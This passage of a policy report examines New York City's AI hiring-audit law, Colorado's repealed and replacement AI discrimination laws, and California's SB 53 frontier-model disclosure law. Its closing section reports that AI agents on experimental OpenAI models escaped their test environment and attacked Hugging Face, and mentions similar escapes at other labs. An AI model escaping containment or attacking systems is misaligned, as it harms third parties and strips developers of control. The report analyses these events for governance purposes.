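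Impact ratios can also mislead when a group is small, because selecting one more person can change the ratio greatly. If eight Native Americans apply and the most selected group has a selection rate of 25 per cent, selecting one of the eight gives a ratio of 0.5 and selecting two gives 1.0. The city therefore lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. As a result, audits often contain nothing about the smallest minorities. Wright and colleagues found that audits omitted 20 per cent of impact ratios for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups.

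Auditors may also combine data from different employers and different jobs. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for engineering jobs, and the reverse for nursing jobs. The ratio between the sexes' selection rates is 0.5 for each job, but 1.0 for the combined data, because the tool selects 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women. This may be a problem in practice too. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study showing that hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

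### How many employers complied

Wright and colleagues tested the law from an applicant's point of view. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports (5 per cent of employers) and 13 notices (3 per cent). Eleven employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had an audit report and 12 had a notice.

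These figures do not mean that 95 per cent of the employers broke the law, because some may not have used such software and others may have decided that theirs was not covered. Of the 26 employers that completed a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which a missing audit is not evidence of a violation because outsiders cannot tell whether the employer needed one. The students also could not see notices that employers emailed to applicants. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it was not typical of the city's job market.

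Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

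Gerchick and colleagues, who work at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because the reports that Wright and colleagues analysed contained about 30 ratios each, and a single low one is enough to put an audit in the 53 per cent. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

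The audits varied widely in quality. When there is too little real data, the city allows *test data* and sets no requirements for it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit measured nothing about the tool. In 54 per cent of audits at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the one selected at the highest rate. The law requires a new audit every year that a tool stays in use, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

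### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of its bias audit law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had examined 32 companies and found one problem. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

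Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the ACLU that identified employers with published audits. The city therefore missed problems among employers that had made some effort to comply, and the comparison excludes employers that had published nothing.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints but received few, and many people who tried to complain would have failed. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even a well-run helpline would miss violations, because applicants rarely know what software assessed them. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a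 complaint, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that it had this power.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. The first point is weak, because the department had hardly looked for violations. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to fix the handling of complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits and consult the city's technology office. It also agreed to use interviews and software demonstrations. This could be the most useful change, because officials could check whether an employer gives a tool as little weight as it claims. But the department declined to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

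The department has grown stronger since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm names algorithmic decisions, prices and subscriptions among the department's priorities, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. These changes make a lack of resources a weaker excuse. However, none of the steps the department promised the Comptroller would narrow employers' discretion over whether their tools are covered, or add a pass mark to the audit.

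### The objections

Employers and their representatives object to the cost of local AI rules. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce argues that ten newer bills before the city council could impose significant burdens without matching benefits, and that businesses cannot estimate the cost of standards that officials have yet to write. Employers faced the same uncertainty about Local Law 144 during its long rule-making. The law's running costs are harder to judge, because neither of the two studies of published audits measured what an audit costs. Employers can share the expense, since the law lets a vendor commission one audit for many customers. Each customer can rely on the audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. Shared audits are less informative, however, because a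 reader often cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

The objection about legal exposure is stronger. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.72 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, and the law offers it no protection. If it publishes nothing, it risks a fine that the city has rarely tried to impose. Wright and colleagues think lawyers may reasonably advise clients not to publish. The incentive to withhold results is probably weaker than when they wrote, because an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, though applicants can still sue. The low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found also show that many companies publish poor results anyway. One remedy would be a *safe harbour*, a rule protecting employers from liability based on what they disclose. But if it had no time limit,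 an employer could publish a bad result every year and never fix the tool.

Employers also lack data on race and sex, because many applicants do not state them and the city forbids auditors to guess. Such data were missing in 83 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The gaps can change an audit's result greatly. In the worked example, suppose another 100 applicants had not stated their sex. If all were women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 54 of 400, or 13.5 per cent, and the ratio would fall from 0.72 to 0.54. If it selected them all, the women's rate would be 154 of 400, or 38.5 per cent, and women would be the favoured group.

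Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for real audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8 if everyone with missing data belonged to one group, which they acknowledge is unlikely. If these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, 28 per cent of the ratios would be below 0.8. Employers are right that the published ratios can be unreliable, but that is a better reason to publish the range of possible values than to drop the audits.

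Civil-rights advocates object that disclosure changes little if the law does not require anyone to act on it. The evidence is consistent with this objection but does not prove it, because no one has measured whether discrimination fell. Applicants could rarely find the audits, so they could rarely use them to choose between employers, and even a clear audit would not show whether a human recruiter would be fairer. There are some signs that the law changed what companies do. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City, although that helps applicants only if the people who replaced the software are less biased.

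A pass mark would give the audit results consequences, but a threshold of 0.8 alone would be crude. It would treat a tool that selected applicants at random as fair, and it would give companies another reason to choose flattering data. It also wouldn't affect employers that consider themselves exempt from the law. Wright and colleagues therefore propose covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result, and requiring employers to file their audits in a common public repository. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit before using the tool. Together, these changes would make a missing audit a violation the city could detect. Lawmakers could then add a minimum ratio or, as Colorado tried to do, a legal duty to prevent discrimination.

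## Colorado's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and its repeal

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. The act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in jobs, lending, housing and health care, whereas New York City only requires employers to measure how their software treats different groups. The legislature delayed the act, then repealed it in May 2026 before any company had to comply, and passed a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

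### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to AI systems that made a *consequential decision* or were a substantial factor in one. A consequential decision was one that significantly affected whether, or on what terms, people could get education, employment, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

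The act defined *algorithmic discrimination* as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. Marking applicants down for being women, for example, is differential treatment. Unlawful impact is disparate impact without a legal justification.

Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of such discrimination. Developers also had to tell their customers what data they had trained the system on, what its limits were and how they had tested it for discrimination. Deployers had four further duties:

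1. They had to run a risk programme, with named staff and a written process for finding and reducing discrimination.
2. They had to complete an *impact assessment* every year, and again after any substantial change to the system. It had to describe the system's purpose, data and performance, any risk of discrimination, and what the company had done about that risk.
3. If they discovered that a system had discriminated, they had to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days.
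4. They had to notify people before using the system on them, explain unfavourable decisions, and offer a chance to correct data and to appeal.

The act set no numerical threshold for "reasonable care". But if a company carried out the fairly specific duties the act listed, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. Most deployers with fewer than 50 employees did not need a risk programme or a yearly assessment.

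### A rejected loan applicant

Suppose a woman asks an online lender for $15,000 to buy a car. The lender has 200 employees and uses scoring software that it bought from a developer. The software gives her a low score, partly because her file shows an unpaid debt that she paid off last year. It also marks her down for her ZIP code, where most residents belong to an ethnic minority, although ZIP codes add almost nothing to the accuracy of its predictions. A loan officer looks at the score and turns her down. (The example uses an online lender because the act treated banks as compliant if their own regulators applied rules at least as strict.)

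Under Colorado's 2024 act, a lender would have had to tell a loan applicant beforehand that it was using an AI system. If it rejected her, it would have had to give its main reasons, say how much the system had contributed, and list the kinds of data the system used and their sources. She could then have corrected an inaccurate debt record and, if human review was technically feasible, appealed to a person.

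She probably could not have discovered the effect of her ZIP code, because an explanation covers one decision and this kind of bias is visible only across thousands. The lender's other duties were meant to catch such bias. Suppose the lender approved 60 per cent of applicants from mostly white areas and 42 per cent of those from areas like hers, an impact ratio of 0.7. An honest yearly assessment would have reported that gap and led the lender to test the software without ZIP codes.

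However, the act did not guarantee an honest assessment. The lender wrote it, did not have to publish it, and had to show it to the attorney general only on request. The act did not require an independent auditor, as New York City does, or a particular statistic. The applicant could not have sued under the act, because only the attorney general could enforce it.

### How the act fell

Governor Jared Polis signed the act "with reservations" and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. He objected in particular that it regulated the results of using AI whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. American employment and housing law already covered unintended impact, so this was less novel than he suggested. The act was unusual because it imposed a duty to look for such impact in advance, and did so in so many industries.

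Businesses objected mainly to the broad risk-management duties and the impact assessments, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that lawmakers could agree only on a later starting date. In a special session in August 2025, they moved it from 1 February to 30 June 2026. (The EU has since postponed its own rules for high-risk systems.) A working group set up by the governor then drafted a replacement based on disclosure. Boudjalis's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* describes the draft as a move away from prescriptive rules about how companies govern their systems.

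On 9 April 2026, less than twelve weeks before the act was due to take effect, Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block it. The technology trade group NetChoice welcomed the lawsuit and called the act's requirements "vague and amorphous". On 24 April the U.S. Department of Justice, which has a task force for suing states over AI laws, joined the case on xAI's side. PPC Land (2026) reports that the federal government had never before joined a lawsuit against a state AI law. The same day, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the act for the time being, and a court order on 27 April made that agreement binding.

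Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The lawsuit may have hurried the repeal, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that lawmakers had been trying to revise the act since 2024 and that the new bill had broad support in both parties. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both laws.

### The constitutional arguments

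xAI makes the chatbot Grok. In its complaint, xAI (2026) argues that the act stops developers from "producing speech that the State of Colorado dislikes" and makes them conform to a state orthodoxy on controversial topics. The reasoning runs roughly as follows. A model's answers depend on its developer's choices about what to train it on and what to reward, so the answers are the developer's speech. If the developer is responsible whenever those answers lead to unequal results, it will change the answers. The state has also taken a side, because the act's definition of discrimination leaves out efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Colorado is therefore compelling developers to adopt its own views about race and fairness.

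Colorado never filed an answer, because the court suspended the case before one was due. The standard reply is that discrimination law regulates conduct, even when it affects what people say. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the US Supreme Court remarked that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring requires an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only", but that this does not make the ban a regulation of speech. A credit score that a lender uses to refuse a loan is much more like a hiring decision than an essay.

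xAI's argument is stronger for text that a chatbot writes. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its discrimination law to make a designer create wedding websites with a message she rejected. The 2024 act did exempt chatbots that only provide information, but on the condition that their use policies banned discriminatory or harmful content. That condition gave xAI some grounds for saying that the state was regulating what Grok could say.

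The Justice Department's equal-protection argument is that the act caused the discrimination it was supposed to prevent. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the department claims that the act both compelled and authorised discrimination by race, sex and religion. The department argues that the word "impact" compelled discrimination because a company that found a disparity would fear liability and adjust its system until the disparity disappeared, which the department calls "demographic calibration". It argues that the act's exemption for diversity authorised discrimination. Brett Shumate, an assistant attorney general, added that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results".

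The loan example shows where this goes too far. The lender could close the gap by removing ZIP codes from the software, without treating anyone according to race or making any prediction noticeably worse. It could also add points for minority applicants, but that would be differential treatment and probably unlawful. The act covered only unlawful impact, so a lender with a good business reason for a disparity did not have to remove it.

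The Justice Department is right about the incentive, though. A lender cannot be sure in advance which disparities a court will accept, and quietly adjusting scores may cost less than defending a lawsuit. The diversity exemption was also hard to defend, although it was narrower than the department implied, because it covered only efforts to widen the pool of applicants or customers and could not legalise anything federal law bans. The legislature could have deleted the exemption without weakening any of the companies' duties.

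xAI also claimed that key terms were too vague and that the act regulated business outside Colorado. The court decided none of these questions. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, which reproduces the court's record, shows that a magistrate judge granted a joint request from the parties. The judge's reasons were that a halt would save everyone money and harm nobody, and the order does not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. It is therefore wrong to describe the 2024 act as a law that a court struck down.

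### What replaced it

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. To meet that standard, the software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The new law covers most of the same areas as the old one, but not legal services.

| | 2024 act (never in force) | 2026 law (from 1 January 2027) |
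|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk programme | Required | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Every year | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | Dropped |
| Developer's information for deployers | Included how it had tested for discrimination | Intended uses, kinds of training data, known limits and risks, instructions for use |
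| Notice before the decision | Given to each person | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Main reasons and the software's contribution | Description of the decision and the software's role within 30 days; more on request |
| Correcting data | Yes | Yes, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
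| Who can enforce it | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The new law is firmer than the old one in some respects. It defines human review as review by someone who is trained, has the power to overrule the decision, looks at the relevant evidence, and does not simply default to the software's output. It also states that both developers and deployers can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, in proportion to their fault, and it voids contract terms that protect either of them from paying for its own discrimination.

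The car buyer would now see a general notice on the lender's website. Within 30 days of the rejection, the lender would have to explain the decision and the software's part in it. This adds less for her than it would for a job applicant, because federal law already requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The lender can send one notice for both purposes if it contains everything Colorado requires. She could then ask which software the lender had used, who made it, and what data went into it. If she found the old debt, she could have it corrected and ask for a person to reconsider her application, which might well get her the loan.

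Her ZIP code is accurate, so there is nothing to correct. The reviewer must be able to see the main factors behind her score, so they might notice that her ZIP code was one of them and could approve her anyway. But the new law does not require the lender to check whether the software does the same to other people, or to change it if it does.

### The rules and the lawsuit in late 2026

The new law requires the attorney general to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. His office's page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, lists a first draft on 11 August and a public hearing on 26 October. He issued a revised draft on 6 October. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the August draft would require companies to give the principal reasons for a decision, and citing "internal policies" would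 not be enough. This would restore a requirement of the 2024 act that the new statute leaves out.

The most important dispute is over when software "materially influences" a decision. In New York City, an employer can escape the law by saying that it gives a tool little weight. The revised Colorado draft makes this harder by presuming that an output about the applicant mattered if the decision-maker saw it and decided accordingly. The company can rebut this presumption, for instance by showing that someone independently reviewed substantial information. In the example, the loan officer saw a low score and refused the loan, so the lender would have to show that the score had not mattered.

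Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. A good reviewer will often agree with a good tool, so accuracy alone triggers the presumption. That is true, but only the company knows how its staff reached a decision, and it can keep a record. Without some presumption, the applicant would have to prove what a loan officer was thinking.

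Crenshaw also objects to a rule requiring companies to name their sources of personal data, since a firm that makes many decisions may be unable to trace every source. The rule would be a real burden, but the applicant needs the names to get errors corrected. If the lender tells her only that the debt record came from "a data broker", she does not know whom to contact, and the next lender may buy the same incorrect record. Lenders have had some success with the drafts. Their trade association, the AFSA (2026), thanked the attorney general for specifying when a federal credit notice is sufficient.

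Business groups asked for more time to comply at the October hearing. Crenshaw wants at least twelve months after the rules are final. The attorney general has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. That offer does not bind his successor, Jena Griswold, who won the election in November and takes office in January.

The lawsuit may give companies more time than the attorney general has offered. The April 2026 order also covers any law that replaced the 2024 act in the same legislative session. xAI has 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction, a court order blocking the law. The attorney general may not even open an investigation until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order also protects companies that violate the law in the meantime, and its wording is not limited to xAI.

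If the attorney general adopted the rules on 20 December, xAI would have until 17 January to file. If the court then ruled on 16 April, the state could act only on violations after 30 April, and a lender that sent no explanations in February might never face a penalty. Enforcement in Colorado will probably begin after the start of 2027, which *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the real beginning of the compliance era for such systems. The court's record to mid-November lists no further ruling.

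xAI will have a harder case against the new law. The duty to prevent discrimination is gone, and so is the exemption for diversity, which leaves the equal-protection claim with little to attack. A general chatbot is outside the law if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and its use policy forbids using it for them. Unlike the old exemption, this one does not depend on what the chatbot may say.

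The remaining requirements are mostly compelled disclosure. xAI has challenged disclosure on free-speech grounds in California too, where a state law requires developers to summarise their training data. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that a trial court refused xAI an injunction and the company has appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues in that appeal that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. If the appeal court disagreed, Colorado's notices and explanations would also be at risk, although the ruling would not bind courts in Colorado.

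### A workable law or a shifted burden

Supporters of the change think Colorado replaced an unworkable law with a usable one. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift of focus from the technology to its outcomes, and the National Law Review calls the new version a more targeted model. A small lender can more easily understand a duty to send a notice within 30 days than a duty to take reasonable care against every foreseeable kind of discrimination. Applicants may benefit too, because a definite right to have a trained person look at the evidence could help more of them than a report kept on file.

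However, the 2024 act never took effect, so nobody showed that it was unworkable, and nobody could test companies' predictions of high costs. PYMNTS's description is also only partly right, because an unfavourable outcome triggers the new duties, but none of them concerns whether outcomes are fair between groups.

Opponents argue that the change moves the burden from the company to the person it harmed. The 2024 act required lenders to look for discrimination before anyone complained. Under the new law, a rejected applicant has to read the notice, suspect a mistake and ask for a review. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the draft rules by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, argues that a right to review needs more than an invitation to appeal, because people cannot challenge a decision unless they can identify the grounds for it.

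Even a well-informed applicant can do little about bias in the software. Suppose the lender rejects 10,000 people a year, and 400 of them would have got a loan if the software had ignored ZIP codes. If 5 per cent of rejected applicants ask for a review, about 20 of the 400 will be among them. Even if the reviewers approve all 20, the other 380 still have no loan, and the software goes on rejecting people like them. A single comparison of approval rates could have exposed the problem for everyone. Lawyers can still make that comparison in a discrimination lawsuit, but someone must first be suspicious enough to sue, and federal agencies now give such cases low priority.

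The new law therefore seems about as good as the old one for correcting a mistake in one person's file, but considerably worse for finding a pattern of discrimination. How much the repeal weakened protection depends on how honestly companies would have assessed themselves, and New York City's experience gives little reason to expect honest assessments.

Applicants cannot enforce either version themselves, so both depend on the attorney general's staff. The legislature gave the office $46,190 for the new law's first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee. Each violation can cost a company up to $20,000 under Colorado's consumer protection law. But the company must first get 60 days to fix any violation the office considers fixable, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement expires in 2030, as does the attorney general's duty to report each January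 on cases and warnings. That duty begins in 2028, so it will produce only two reports.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center and two other consumer groups want the attorney general to close what they see as loopholes. Their requests include a broader definition of consequential decisions and a risk assessment before a company starts using a system. An assessment would help people like the car buyer more than another notice would. But the statute lets the attorney general only "implement and clarify" its terms. Companies could argue in court that a rule requiring assessments does neither, because the legislature had just removed them.

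## California's safety disclosure law for the most advanced models

California was the first American state to regulate frontier models directly. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can sue them for a fine if they don't. This modest law came a year after the governor vetoed a more demanding bill, whereas Colorado passed a demanding law before replacing it with a modest one.

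### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and more than $100 million to train. The final version had five main requirements for their developers:

1. Take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of this.
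2. Be able to shut down every copy of the model under its control, before training began.
3. Write a safety protocol, follow it and publish a redacted copy.
4. Hire an independent auditor every year from 2026.
5. Report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill let the attorney general seek penalties if a developer broke one of these rules and the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or put the public in imminent danger. It did not make developers pay for every harm their models caused. The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For the models the bill covered, the maximum was therefore at least $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, a board would also have had to approve new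 regulations before they took effect.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. Its supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, calls an unusual move on a state bill. Most of the large companies wanted no regulation from the state, whereas Stigler expected industries to acquire the regulation they want.

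Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill applied strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether it was used in a high-risk setting. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His point about size is a fair criticism of any threshold based on computing power, but his point about settings is weaker, because a sufficiently capable model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it.

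Newsom then convened a group of experts. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put these recommendations into law. The newsletter calls SB 53 a weaker sequel to SB 1047.

Anthropic supported SB 53. OpenAI, the Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed it and wanted a national policy instead, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the loss of safety and liability provisions to technology industry lobbying.

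Changes between drafts partly support this account. A July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version that covered developers with more than $100 million in revenue and required them to disclose whether they could shut down their models. The final act raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and dropped the disclosure requirement. The July version also let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, whereas the final act only has a state department recommend changes each year. One change made the law broader, since the July version defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while 50 deaths or serious injuries are enough under the final act.

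### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later training such as fine-tuning, which avoids one of the problems Ball found in older thresholds. A frontier developer counts as *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

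| | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Not required | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Transparency report on each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Risks from using models inside the company | Not required | Send the state a summary, normally every three months |
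| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The same |
| Misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Forbidden | Forbidden, along with misleading statements about following its framework |
| Maximum fine | None in this act | $1 million per violation |

A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a model as capable as the leading companies' models but have far fewer duties. If it failed to report an incident, it would break the law, but the act's penalty clause would not apply. Section 1 described this drawback of exempting small companies.

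The act addresses *catastrophic risk*, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The act does not cover discrimination, fraud against individual customers or lost jobs.

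A company must publish a transparency report when it *deploys* a model, which means making it available to others for a purpose other than developing or testing it. A model that stays inside the company needs no public report, however capable it is. For these models, the state relies on the company's framework, which must cover the risks of internal use, and on the confidential summaries. Both go further than most of the 2023 promises, which concerned models about to be released.

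Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they have to describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

### How a published promise becomes a legal duty

In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and stay within the limits they had set themselves. SB 53 turns this arrangement into law for large frontier developers, and it works in four steps:

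1. The developer writes a framework on ten topics. They include how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased weights.
2. It publishes the framework, which it then has a legal duty to follow.
3. With each new model, it publishes a summary of the assessments and other steps it took under the framework.
4. Anyone can compare the two documents. If they do not match, the attorney general can sue.

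Suppose a company states in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then releases a model before the laboratory has finished. In 2024 the company would have risked bad publicity. Now it has violated the act even if the model turns out to be harmless, and the state does not have to prove that the company was careless. This makes the duty to follow a framework much easier to enforce than Colorado's duty of "reasonable care", at least when the company has written its framework clearly.

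The act sets no minimum for what the framework must promise. A company that promises outside tests can break the law by skipping them, but a company that explains that it uses no outside evaluators doesn't face that risk. Ambitious promises therefore carry more legal risk than modest ones, and vague promises carry the least. A developer can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The act therefore seems to let a company relax a rule, release a model the next day and tell the public four weeks later.

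The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue even for a company that only just counts as large. In the race described in Section 1, only a penalty of more than $150 million would have stopped the firms from hurrying. The law therefore has to work mostly through embarrassment and the trouble a company could have with investors, customers or a court if the state proved that it had misled the public about safety.

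### The first complaints

The first test of the law came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capabilities as high. The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against the model misbehaving on its own, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026).

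OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what the framework meant. OpenAI said the safeguards applied only if a model also had a high degree of autonomy, which its tests had not found. Intelligibberish's blog post *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It added that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

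Enforcement was difficult in this first case because OpenAI had written the ambiguous rule and was also the first to interpret it. A court could decide what the rule meant only if the attorney general sued.

The second, simpler complaint concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to satisfy the law. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework commits the company to assessing each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In each category, the model gets a risk tier from one to three, which determines the safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project alleged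 in September that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had published results for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, an older internal document that it called the foundation of its approach. Under that document, it had rated Astra's cyber capabilities "critical", the highest level. OpenAI said the new framework explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. However, the Midas Project says the older document has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated.

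OpenAI's reply does not seem to answer the complaint. If it never assigned the tiers, it did not follow its framework. If it assigned them privately, it should have summarised the results in its transparency reports, at least for the categories that involve catastrophic risk. OpenAI may have a defence in the framework's exact wording, or in some explanation it has not given publicly. The act does not define what counts as one violation. The maximum fine would be $3 million if the attorney general proved one violation for each release, or $12 million if each missing tier counted separately.

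The complaints show that outsiders can check whether companies comply with a law like SB 53. Its coverage is much clearer than that of New York City's law, because only a few well-known companies train frontier models. A small nonprofit could find the missing tiers by reading documents that SB 53 required OpenAI to publish. But only the attorney general can recover a fine, and his known actions against OpenAI concern a different matter.

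### Why the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on experimental OpenAI models and had got out of their test environment onto the public internet. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it days later.

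OpenAI disclosed the attack itself, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, none of these incidents triggered the law. Pho likewise reports that the state considered the attack to be below the reporting threshold. The reason is the definition of a *critical safety incident*, which has four parts:

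1. **Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and a person dies or is injured.** At Hugging Face the model was the intruder, and there were no reported injuries.
2. **A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.** An unsupervised cyberattack is on the act's list of dangerous conduct, and so is evading the developer's control. But the act counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
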